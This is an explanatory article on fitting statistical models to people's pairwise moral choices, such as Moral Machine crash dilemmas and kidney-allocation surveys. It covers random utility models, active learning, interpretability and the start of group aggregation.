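# Learning group moral preferences from pairwise choices, and what to do when people contradict themselves or each other

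## What does it mean to learn moral preferences from choices between two options?

To learn moral preferences from pairwise choices, researchers repeatedly ask people to choose between two outcomes of a moral dilemma, then fit a statistical model that predicts their choices. They have mostly studied whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash and which patient should get a donated kidney. Some propose letting the fitted models decide such cases on people's behalf, or help decide them. The work draws on machine learning and on social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision.

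A typical question looks like this. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people to choose which of two patients should receive a kidney when only one is available:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 25 | 20 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 |
| Weekly hours of work possible afterwards | 10 | 30 |
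| Weight | normal | overweight |

Participants had to choose which of two patients should get a kidney. Patient A would gain more years of life from it and has one more person to look after. Patient B has waited two years longer and could work more after the transplant. The participants knew nothing else about the two patients. In 63% of their answers, they gave the kidney to patient A.

### From answers to a decision

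A pairwise comparison is a question that shows two options and asks which one to choose. With enough answers, a researcher can try to predict the answers to questions that nobody has asked yet. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes the full process. Researchers collect choices, perhaps a few dozen from each person, fit a model to each person's choices, and combine these models into one that represents everybody. When a new case comes up, a machine applies the combined model to the available options, which in this paper's system means holding a vote among the predicted preferences.

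The models represent each option, such as a patient or a pedestrian, as a list of features. A feature is a recorded property of the option, such as a patient's years on the waiting list. Properties missing from the list have no effect on the prediction. Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, raise the case of a patient who has made a large donation to medical research. Somebody has to decide before the survey starts whether the donation is relevant to who gets a kidney. Critics object to some of the features that researchers have chosen.

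The model gives each option a number called its utility. The higher an option's utility, the more often the model predicts that the person will choose it. Each feature has a weight, which is how much one unit of the feature adds to or subtracts from the utility. Suppose one person's weights are one point for each year of life gained, four for each dependent, one for each year of waiting, a tenth of a point for each weekly hour of work, and minus two for being overweight. Patient A gets 39 points and patient B gets 32, so the model predicts that this person will choose A. Suppose a second person has the same weights, except that they care more about waiting and give it five points a year. Patient A now gets 59 points and patient B gets 60, so the model predicts that this person will choose B only slightly more often than A.

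Researchers infer these weights from the choices by looking for the ones that best fit the recorded answers, so nobody has to state them. They also choose how finely to describe the options. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, translated the characters in car-crash dilemmas into more abstract features such as "female", "old" and "doctor". An old woman then counts under both "old" and "female", so choices about old men also provide evidence about the weight people give her.

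An individual model is fitted to one person's answers. An aggregate model is a single model that represents a group, such as the participants in one survey or the population of a country.

Developers of language models fit reward models in the same way. People compare two answers to the same request, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher number. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that get high numbers, as *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) describes.

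### Why anyone wants such models

The alternative is to write the moral rules into the program. Noothigattu and colleagues see the main obstacle as the lack of agreed principles, which philosophers have debated for centuries. Even if people agreed on principles, the program would need a theory precise enough to pick out the right action in a wide range of situations. Conitzer and colleagues point out that such a theory would presumably have to include numbers. Learning from choices doesn't require anyone to state such a theory, since people who could never write down their moral rules can still say who should get the kidney.

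One could also leave the decisions to humans. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why this may not work. When a car is about to crash, there is no time to consult anyone. Other decisions, such as which advertisement to show to whom, are too small to ask a person about individually, although together they may matter a great deal. And some moral decisions involve a computation that people cannot do.

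Their own example of the last problem is kidney exchange. A patient with a willing but incompatible donor can swap donors with another such patient, and an algorithm searches the pool for the best set of swaps. Most exchanges also give the possible transplants priority numbers. According to Freedman and colleagues, a committee often sets these ad hoc, using a formula that outsiders cannot easily inspect. This seems to be the most favourable case for learned models, because the program already uses numbers that somebody chose, rather than a panel that thinks carefully about each patient. The open question is where those numbers should come from.

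Conitzer and colleagues hoped that a system combining many people's views might be morally better than any single person, because individual mistakes would be "washed out in the aggregate". They were responding to the worry that a machine trained on human judgements could at best reach human-level morality. Conitzer (2023) repeated the idea in lecture slides, describing the errors of individuals as "voted out".

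This argument is statistical, and errors cancel only if they are roughly independent and point in different directions. If most of a population shares a prejudice, the combined model will have it too, with less noise around it. Calling a choice a mistake also assumes that there was a right answer and the person missed it. Someone who misread the table made a mistake, but two people who read it carefully and weigh years of life against years of waiting differently may not have. If neither did, combining their views produces a compromise between them and doesn't correct an error.

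But Conitzer and colleagues also say that a moral AI system need not dictate one true answer, and that it may be enough to know how much various groups value different factors. Its builders could then adopt the values of a particular person or group, combine models of many people by voting, or use only the values that everyone shares.

### The Moral Machine

Most of the data on self-driving cars comes from the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and their colleagues opened in June 2016. In one scene, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer.

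*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by over 2.3 million participants.

The site generates dilemmas in sessions of 13. Each dilemma sets two groups of one to five characters against each other, drawn from 20 types including a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, doctors, executives, athletes, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. One dilemma in each session is entirely random. The other twelve test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, humans against pets, and more lives against fewer. The site also randomly varies which group survives if the car does nothing, whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine factors and about 26 million possible dilemmas.

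For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely people were to spare one side of the contrast than the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 49 percentage points. One of the two groups always dies, so the younger group survived in about three answers out of four. People showed weaker but clear preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, executives over homeless people, and those crossing legally over those crossing illegally. The preference for pedestrians over passengers was weak.

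Almost half a million participants filled in a survey about themselves. Their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion made little difference to their preferences, and none reversed a preference. For instance, both men and women favoured sparing women, and women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and grouped them by the similarity of their preferences. Three clusters came out:

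- A Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe.
- An Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The preference for sparing the young is much less pronounced here.
- A Southern cluster, with Latin America, France and some countries under French influence. People here favour the young, women and the fit more strongly than elsewhere, and humans over pets less strongly.

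Some of the differences correlate with economic and social conditions, though Awad and colleagues do not claim to have found the causes. In countries with more economic inequality, participants treated characters of high and low status more differently. In richer countries with a stronger rule of law, they were less tolerant of jaywalkers.

The results don't settle how cars should be programmed. The participants were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues describe them as arguably close to the tech-savvy population interested in driverless cars. Every scene also presents the deaths as certain and the characters as perfectly recognisable, which would not reliably be true on a real road. Even a widely shared preference may be one the law should not follow. In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving ruled out any distinction by personal features such as age, which conflicts with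 the preference for sparing the young, one of the three strongest in the data. Awad and colleagues do not say the commission should have followed that preference, but they do say that policymakers who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices a child.

The averages are also not models in the sense described above, since they summarise what people chose without giving each option a utility. Other researchers have fitted such models to the data, which are still in use. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) treats each of 137 countries as a voter with its own 24 weights, estimated from its residents' answers. Models of individuals have less data to draw on, since one session yields only 13 answers per person. Kim and colleagues fitted them to just eight answers per person by using the whole group's answers to inform each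 member's estimate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) includes only people who had given between 100 and 500 answers.

### The kidney surveys

For kidneys there is no single large dataset. There are several small surveys, in which far fewer people answer more questions each.

Freedman and colleagues described patients by three features with two values each: age (30 or 70), drinking before the diagnosis (rare or frequent), and other health problems (none, or skin cancer in remission). This gives eight possible patients and 28 pairs, and each of the 289 participants judged all 28. Later surveys have more features, which create too many combinations for one person to judge. Boerstler and colleagues used four features in one study and five in another. The interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used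 six features and gave each person only three comparisons. Keswani and colleagues used eight features: child dependents, years of life gained, drinks per day before the diagnosis, past violent crimes, obesity, hours of work after the transplant, years on the waiting list, and the chance that the body rejects the kidney.

In the surveys by Boerstler and Keswani, participants judged 60 pairs per session. They returned on other days for further sessions, up to ten in Boerstler's survey and up to five in Keswani's. The researchers drew the patients' features at random for most pairs. A few pairs were attention checks with an obvious answer, such as one in which a patient would gain no years of life and was certain to reject the kidney. The same six pairs appeared in every session, with the order of the features and the positions of the two patients shuffled to make them harder to recognise.

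### Disagreement and instability

The repeated pairs let us separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, which a one-off survey mixes together. The two patients in the table above were one of these pairs. Participants chose patient A in 63% of answers and patient B in 37%. Part of this split is disagreement between participants, but participants also contradicted themselves. On average, a participant made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time, so about one answer in seven went the other way. Keswani and colleagues use the term response instability for one person answering the same dilemma differently on different occasions.

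If a survey asks each person each question only once, an even split on a dilemma could mean that half of the people would always choose A and the other half always B, or that everyone is torn and chooses more or less at random. The results would look the same. Boerstler and colleagues repeated another pair that split almost evenly, 53% to 47%, yet participants again made their usual choice 86% of the time. Most of that split therefore came from disagreement between people rather than inconsistency within them, which a single round of questions could not have shown. The Moral Machine data cannot settle such cases directly, because with 26 million possible dilemmas a visitor will almost never see the same one twice.

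Whether people contradict each other or themselves also affects what to do next. If people disagree with each other, someone has to decide whose view counts and for how much, and asking everyone again won't make that easier. If one person wavers, asking again may well help, but how to use the new answers depends on the cause. Averaging several answers makes sense if the person was tired, while the latest answer is more trustworthy if they really changed their mind. A single model fitted to everyone's pooled answers can't separate disagreement from wavering, because a minority that consistently disagrees with the majority looks the same in the model as people who can't make up their minds.

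## How does a set of choices become a predictive model?

A person who answers 60 kidney questions produces 60 rows of data. Each row lists the features of two patients and records which one the person chose. To predict the next answer, a researcher needs a formula that takes the features of two patients and gives the probability that this person chooses the first.

The usual formulas are random utility models. In these models, random noise shifts each option's utility at the moment of choice, and the person picks whichever option then has the higher utility. The noise represents whatever makes someone answer differently from time to time, such as tiredness or a misread table. The larger the difference in utility between two options, the less likely the noise is to change which one the person picks.

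### The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models

Researchers usually make the utility linear in the features. For a patient with features x₁ to xₙ and a person with weights w₁ to wₙ:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The Bradley–Terry model turns two utilities into a probability like this:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

This is the same as saying that the log-odds of choosing A equal u(A) − u(B). The formula follows if each option's noise is independent and has a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. The Thurstone–Mosteller model has normally distributed noise instead:

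P(A over B) = Φ(u(A) − u(B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Noothigattu and colleagues used this model for the Moral Machine data. They gave each option's noise a variance of one half, so that the difference between two options' noise terms has a variance of one.

Take two patients with three of the features from the first kidney survey by Boerstler and colleagues, and a person with made-up weights:

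| | Weight | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of life gained | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Dependents | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Drinks per day | −0.2 | 0 | 2 |
| **Utility** | | **1.6** | **1.4** |

Patient A's utility is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Patient B's is 0.8 + 1.0 − 0.4 = 1.4. The difference is 0.2, and 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2)) is 0.55, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that this person gives A the kidney 55% of the time. With the same weights, the Thurstone–Mosteller model gives 58%. But if both models were fitted to the same answers, the Thurstone–Mosteller weights would be smaller by a factor of roughly 1.7, and the predictions would be almost identical.

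The ratios of the weights show how the person trades one feature against another. One dependent counts as much as 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 decades, or a little over six years of life. Each daily drink counts against a patient as much as losing two and a half years. The overall size of the weights shows how consistent the person is. If we double all three weights, the trade-offs stay the same, but the utility difference becomes 0.4 and the probability rises to 60%. Someone with a weight of 1.0 on dependents therefore doesn't necessarily care more about them than someone with 0.5, since the first person may just answer more predictably.

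The probabilities also don't measure how much a patient is worth. Noothigattu and colleagues point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that society values the young patient nine times as highly. They say this mistake is arguably the main weakness of the kidney exchange system by Freedman and colleagues, which added up such numbers as if they were the benefit of each transplant.

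Some applications drop the probability. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, each country chooses whichever outcome has the higher utility in its Bradley–Terry model, so a 55% preference counts as much as a 95% one.

### Fitting the weights

Since both utilities are linear, their difference depends only on the differences between the features:

u(A) − u(B) = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ)

If both patients have two dependents, the number of dependents does not affect the prediction. Because only the differences between the patients matter, standard regression methods are enough to fit these models. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with linear utility is logistic regression, with the feature differences as inputs, the choice as the output and no constant term. Fitting a Thurstone–Mosteller model is probit regression on the same differences.

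The standard approach is to look for the weights that make the recorded answers most probable. Let y be 1 if the person chose A and 0 if they chose B, and let p be the model's probability for A. The log-likelihood adds up the following over all answers:

ℓ(w) = Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

An answer that the model gave a probability of 0.9 lowers the log-likelihood by about 0.1, while one it gave a probability of 0.1 lowers it by about 2.3.

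Even with many weights, a search for the maximum can't get stuck on a false peak, where every small change makes the fit worse although a much better fit exists elsewhere. A single answer in favour of A contributes log p, which has slope 1 − p when plotted against the utility difference. As the difference grows, p grows, so the slope falls and the curve bends downwards. The same holds for answers in favour of B. Because the utility difference is a linear function of the weights, each answer's contribution never bends upwards in any direction as the weights change. The sum therefore never bends upwards either, so it can't have two peaks with a valley between them. The Thurstone–Mosteller model has the same property.

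Even so, there may be no single best set of weights. If every patient in the survey has as many daily drinks as dependents, only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, so many combinations fit equally well. And if some set of weights gets all of a person's answers right, multiplying those weights by ten always improves the fit, so they grow without limit. The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the log-likelihood, equal to (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, explains that this amounts to assuming beforehand that the weights are normally distributed around zero with variance 1/λ. The penalty matters most when there are few answers per weight, as with the 13 answers from one Moral Machine session.

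Suppose the fitting starts with all weights at zero, so the model gives every patient a utility of zero and every choice a probability of 0.5. The person then sees the two patients above and chooses A. The prediction error is the outcome (1, for choosing A) minus the predicted probability, or 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The feature differences between A and B are +1 decade, −2 dependents and −2 drinks. Multiplying them by the error gives (0.5, −1, −1), the direction in which the fit improves fastest. After one step of size 0.1, the weights are 0.05, −0.1 and −0.1, and the probability of choosing A has risen from 0.50 to 0.61.

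The weight on dependents has moved the wrong way, since the person we imagined gives it +0.5. This happened because one answer can't show which of the three differences decided the choice, so the update changes all three weights. Now suppose the person compares two patients who differ only in that one has two dependents and the other has none, and chooses the one with dependents. The model gave this choice a probability of 0.45, so the error is 0.55, and the same calculation raises the weight on dependents by 0.11, to just above zero. The lower the probability the model gave an answer, the more that answer changes the weights. The Elo system for rating chess players works the same way, as the Stanford slides note. A full fit adds up these corrections over all the answers and repeats the step until they cancel out.

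The guarantee against false peaks has a price. Imagine someone who picks whichever patient is better off on more features, and three patients like these:

| | Dependents | Decades of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient X | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Patient Y | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Patient Z | 0 | 2 | 4 |

X beats Y on dependents and waiting time, Y beats Z on dependents and life gained, and Z beats X on life gained and waiting time. This person's preferences form a cycle, which no assignment of one number to each patient can reproduce. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that a model can produce such a cycle only if its choice probability is not log-concave. Log-concavity rules out false peaks, so a researcher who wants to allow for cycles has to accept a harder search with no guarantee of finding the best fit.

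### Trees, networks and learned rules

A linear model also assumes that the second dependent adds as much to a patient's score as the first, and that a dependent counts the same whatever else is true of the patient. Many people don't decide this way. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) cites an interview study in which 10 of 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules when deciding about kidney patients.

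Several other kinds of model can represent such rules. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether patient A has any dependents, that ends in a prediction. It handles thresholds and exceptions easily but needs many tests to approximate a gradual trade-off. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. This usually improves accuracy, but the resulting model is harder to interpret. A neural network passes the features through layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions. With enough data it can approximate almost any rule, but its parameters mean nothing individually.

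Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, propose something between a linear model and these more flexible ones. Their model has two stages. First, a learned "editing rule" h turns each feature's value into a score. Then the model adds up the scores and compares the two patients, for instance with the Bradley–Terry formula:

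P(A over B) = σ( Σ [ hᵢ(aᵢ) − hᵢ(bᵢ) ] ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If every editing rule multiplies its feature by a weight, this model is the same as the linear model. But the rule for dependents could instead give 0 points for no dependents and 0.5 points for one or more. In the example, patient B would then get 0.5 points instead of 1.0 for two dependents, and the probability of choosing A would rise from 0.55 to 0.67. An editing rule can also depend on another feature, so that life gained might count only for patients without dependents.

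Cousins and colleagues derive this kind of model from five axioms about choice probabilities:

- **Complementarity.** The order of the two options makes no difference. If A has a probability of 0.55 against B, B has 0.45 against A.
- **Weak transitivity.** The probabilities for A over B and for B over C determine the probability for A over C, and do so continuously.
- **Codomain span.** For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is some other possible patient who gives exactly that probability.
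- **Noninteractive compositionality.** If we know how changing the dependents alone and the drinks alone would affect the choice, we can work out the effect of changing both.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** This is a weaker version of the fourth axiom, which allows a few chosen features to alter how the others count.

The first three axioms imply that each option has a single number, and that the choice probability is an S-shaped function of the difference between the two options' numbers. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, someone who chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 60% of the time chooses A over C 69% of the time, because the log-odds add. The fourth axiom makes each option's number a sum with one term for each feature, and the fifth allows the terms to depend on context. If the terms are also linear, the result is logistic or probit regression, depending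 on the S-shaped function.

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as weaker than those of classical choice theory. As they say, weak transitivity on its own does not assume a single underlying utility, but the first three axioms together lead to one, so the model can't represent the person who counts features and whose choices form a cycle. Codomain span can't literally hold in the surveys. The first survey has four features with three values each, and the 81 possible patients can't produce every probability between 0 and 1. The axioms describe an idealised decision-maker, as Cousins and colleagues acknowledge, and real people are known to violate both transitivity and complementarity.

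### How accurate are they?

To compare the models, Cousins and colleagues used the answers that Boerstler and colleagues had collected over ten days. After removing the repeated pairs and the sessions with failed attention checks, they had about 383 answers from each of 15 people in the first survey and about 330 from each of 40 people in the second. They fitted every model separately to each person, using 70% of the answers, and tested it on the other 30%. They also invented five decision-makers who follow known rules, and simulated 1,000 choices for each. These are the average accuracies:

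| Model | First survey | Second survey | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on feature differences | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Bradley–Terry with a neural network as utility | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

Cousins and colleagues call the fifth model "Bradley–Terry", which could mislead a reader who looks only at the numbers, because its utility comes from a two-layer neural network. The Bradley–Terry model with linear utility is the logistic regression in the first row, and it does much better in the second survey.

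For real people, the plain linear model predicts about as well as anything else. The two-stage model is at most one percentage point more accurate on average, and the two were comparably accurate for every participant. A drift-diffusion model, which also uses response times, reached 89% and 88%. The more flexible models probably do no better because they have only two or three hundred answers to learn from. The trees and the neural network also had to learn from those answers that the difference between the patients is what matters, whereas the logistic regression had this built in.

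The two-stage model does better with the simulated people, but Cousins and colleagues built these to use the sort of thresholds and shortcuts that their model can represent. The exception is a simulated person who just counts how many features favour each patient. For this person, the two-stage model did not beat the other models in their comparison. Counting features can produce cycles, so no model that gives each patient one number can match it exactly.

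No model could reach 100% accuracy. If a person chooses A 55% of the time when shown the same pair, the best prediction for that pair is A, which is wrong 45% of the time.

### What a simple model missed in the Moral Machine

Flexible models have an advantage when they can learn from millions of answers instead of hundreds. In *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used that advantage to improve a simple model. They took 12.5 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The simple model gave each of the 20 types of character a utility, added up the utilities on each side, and subtracted penalties for crossing illegally and for being on the side that the car must swerve to save. It correctly predicted 76.3% of the decisions held back for testing. A neural network predicted 77.4%, but it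 overtook the simple model only when trained on more than about 100,000 decisions.

The gap of one percentage point was concentrated in certain kinds of dilemma, in which the simple model was wrong about what the majority chose. In one of them, a car heads for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and can swerve into a cat that is crossing legally. In this dilemma, 78% of participants saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in utility between a woman and a cat.

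To find such failures, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, compared the simple model with the network's predictions rather than with the data. They argue that in a very large dataset, the largest gaps between the simple model and the data are mostly noise. The largest gap came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill four people rather than a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% did so, which suggests that something was wrong with the data for this one. The network had learned from all the similar dilemmas, so its predictions were less affected by odd results in any one of them.

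They looked through the largest disagreements, guessed what they had in common, added a feature for it and refitted the model, then repeated the process. The first additions were a rule favouring humans in any choice between humans and animals, and a rule favouring the young when age is the main difference. After four rounds, on a slightly larger dataset of 15.2 million decisions, the simple model's accuracy had risen from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's. A lookup table that always gives the majority's choice in each dilemma gets 80.4%. This is a generous upper limit because the table includes the answers it predicts.

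The comparison also turned up three less obvious patterns. Agrawal and colleagues tested each in a new experiment, with their predictions registered in advance:

- The rule in favour of humans does not fully extend to criminals. Participants saved criminals from dogs 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people, and this held in all 18 comparisons.
- Participants excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared, and there was no significant difference in seven of the eight cases where Agrawal and colleagues expected none.
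- If there is no crossing signal and the car is heading for a man rather than a woman, or for a large person rather than an athlete, participants treat him or her almost as if they were crossing illegally. Women and athletes get more benefit of the doubt. All eight predictions held.

The second pattern shows a limit of linear models. Adding the same adult to both sides of a choice between a girl and an old woman doesn't change a linear model's prediction, because the adult cancels out. But it did change participants' choices, perhaps because an adult should have known better than to lead a child across. No choice of weights can capture this effect, so somebody has to notice the pattern and add a feature for it.

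### Choosing the next question

Models of individuals have much less data to learn from, because few people will answer hundreds of questions about kidneys. Active learning tries to get more information from each answer by choosing the next question based on how informative it is likely to be, given the answers so far.

If the model already gives a probability p of 0.99 that someone will choose A, their answer will probably change the model very little. In logistic regression, the information in an answer is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5. Other things being equal, the comparison with a probability of 0.55 in the example above provides 25 times as much information as one with a probability of 0.99.

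*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests two ways to choose the next question. One picks the pair closest to the model's dividing line between choosing A and choosing B. The other, a Bayesian method, tracks the range of utility functions that could explain the answers so far and picks the question whose answer would narrow that range most. The difference matters because the model can give A and B equal odds for two reasons. The estimates of the person's weights may still be uncertain, in which case asking helps, or the estimates may be good and the person may be torn.

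Keswani and colleagues compared active learning with picking questions at random. They simulated people with randomly drawn weights on 3 to 15 features, asked them up to 50 questions, and tested the fitted models on 1,000 further comparisons. Active learning was always more accurate as long as the simulated people kept the same linear weights and answered without noise. Keswani and colleagues then violated these assumptions one at a time.

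**The person's preferences change partway through.** With five features, if a person switched to using only their most important feature after ten questions, the Bayesian method was ahead of random questions again within ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both methods did no better than random questions for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. They had chosen their earlier questions to estimate weights that the person no longer had.

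**The model is the wrong kind.** Some simulated people chose using decision trees, some used combinations of features, and some relied on features the researcher hadn't recorded. Active learning still helped when the mismatch between the model and the way people chose was small, for example when they used only a few combinations of features. It helped less as the mismatch grew, and when people used decision trees and there were few features, it was sometimes worse than asking random questions.

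When answers are noisy, the methods' performance depends on where the noise enters. When a person's weights were fixed and noise affected only the final comparison, the Bayesian method stayed ahead even with a lot of noise. When the weights themselves varied from question to question, at almost every level of variation neither method did better than random questions.

Active learning is useful when someone has settled views and the researcher has roughly the right model. Moral preferences may well be poorly suited to it. Keswani and colleagues note that in the data from Boerstler and colleagues, many participants' weights differed significantly between sessions, and people contradicted themselves more often on pairs they found difficult. Active learning selects close calls, which are likely to be difficult, so much of the survey may consist of the questions people answer least reliably.

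Possible fixes include ignoring the first few answers, giving recent ones more weight, or using a broader class of models. Most of them require the researcher to know in advance what kind of problem to expect. All of this evidence also comes from simulated people who follow fairly simple rules. A test with real participants, some of whom get random questions, would tell us more, but Keswani and colleagues expect it to be expensive and slow.

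### Accuracy and reasons

A model can predict someone's choices well without showing why they make them. For one participant in the first kidney survey, the logistic regression predicted 76% of choices and the two-stage model 78%, a difference within the margin of error. In both models, dependents and drinking matter most and past crimes hardly matter. But according to the two-stage model, life gained matters to this person only if the patient has no dependents, and going from no dependents to one matters far more than going from one to two. The logistic regression can't represent either pattern because it has one fixed weight for each feature.

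The two-stage account may be closer to how this person thinks, but the accuracies don't establish that, and nobody asked the participant. Cousins and colleagues could check the learned rules directly only for the simulated people, whose real rules they knew. They say user studies still need to test whether the models are as interpretable as they seem.

A linear model can even be wrong about which features matter most. Kitch and Shah studied ratings rather than pairwise choices, and assumed only that a better score on a criterion never lowers the overall rating. They prove that if the true rule is not linear and some combinations of scores are much rarer than others in the data, a linear fit can reverse which of two criteria matters more. Something similar could happen with kidneys. Suppose someone cares a lot about whether a patient has any dependents, but not about how many. If nearly all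 the patients in the survey have one or two, the fitted weight on dependents will be close to zero. The kidney surveys mostly avoid this by drawing the features at random, but records of real decisions would not. Kitch and Shah's proofs concern worst cases. On hotel ratings, their more flexible method cut the estimated avoidable error by as much as 69% compared with a linear model, but the improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings. A wrong model may therefore predict almost as well as a better one and still be misleading about what people value.

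A weight can be correct without showing why a person chose as they did. A negative weight on drinking fits both a person who thinks heavy drinkers have a weaker claim to a kidney and one who expects them to damage it. These two people would answer every question in the survey alike, but might disagree once they heard that a patient had stopped drinking. Keswani and colleagues make a related point about the word "utility". A model that adds up numbers doesn't imply that the person is a utilitarian, since the numbers can represent past misconduct as well as future benefits.

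Cousins and colleagues think that accurate prediction may be enough for recommending products, but not for medicine or criminal sentencing, where people expect a justification. *Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning*, a 2026 conference paper, makes the same case more generally and reports survey data in which many users call humanlike reasoning "essential" when an AI system's rationale is important to them.

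But people may not want a model to copy everything about how they decide. In the preprint of their paper, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) give as examples the shortcuts people take when tired and judgements that depend on how a question is worded. They suggest using the two-stage model to find such rules and replacing them with ones the person prefers. This requires asking the person, because we can't tell from the answers alone whether someone who ignored the second dependent was saving effort or thinks that it shouldn't count.

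## How can one model represent a whole group?

A kidney exchange needs one set of priorities, however many people it surveys. There are two main ways to fit a single model to a group's answers. A researcher can pool the answers, as if one person had given them all, and fit one set of scores. Or the researcher can estimate how the weights vary across the population, so that the model describes a range of people instead of one typical person. (It is also possible to fit a model to each person and average the models, as Noothigattu and colleagues did.)

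### Pooling everyone's answers

Freedman and colleagues pooled their participants' answers to set the priorities of a simulated kidney exchange. To choose which patient characteristics to use, they first asked 100 people online to name four that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. People listed age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health-related behaviour such as drinking, and 44 and 9 for other health problems. Dependents came fourth with 18 and 5, and they kept only the top three.

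The instructions gave age as an example, which probably raised its count. People also had to think of the characteristics themselves, so a low count doesn't mean that few would approve of using it. Only nine responses suggested using a criminal record, but more people might have said yes if asked directly.

The 289 people in the main survey then gave 8,092 answers about the eight possible patients. Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to all the answers at once, with one score p for each patient profile:

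P(i over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

This is the usual Bradley–Terry model with p = exp(u), so the logarithm of a score is a utility. Only the ratios between scores affect the predictions, and Freedman and colleagues set the highest score to 1.

| Profile | Age | Drinking | Other health problems | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | none | 94% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
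| 2 | 30 | frequent | none | 63% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | rare | none | 56% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | rare | skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | frequent | none | 24% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | frequent | skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

For example, the model predicts that a random participant will choose profile 3 over profile 2 with probability 0.236 / (0.236 + 0.103), or 70%. Participants counted heavy drinking against a patient more than past cancer.

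Freedman and colleagues also fitted a version with one weight for each of the three features. Their published scores for this version put profile 2 above profile 3, the reverse of their order in the table. This looks like a labelling mistake. In this model, each drawback multiplies a patient's score by a fixed factor, so a young patient with both drawbacks should get 0.291 × 0.132 = 0.038. The published list gives that patient 0.089 and gives 0.038 to an old patient with neither. If the list is in order of rank instead of profile number, the scores fit the model and both versions rank the eight profiles identically.

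The simulated exchange uses the scores only to break ties. The algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can get a medically compatible kidney. Among the matchings that reach this number, it picks the one whose patients have the highest total score. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other patients have type B and donors with type A. The first patient can swap donors with either of the others, but not with both. Two patients get a kidney either way, and the scores determine which type B patient is one of them. Freedman and colleagues did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants, because nobody in the survey had compared groups of different sizes.

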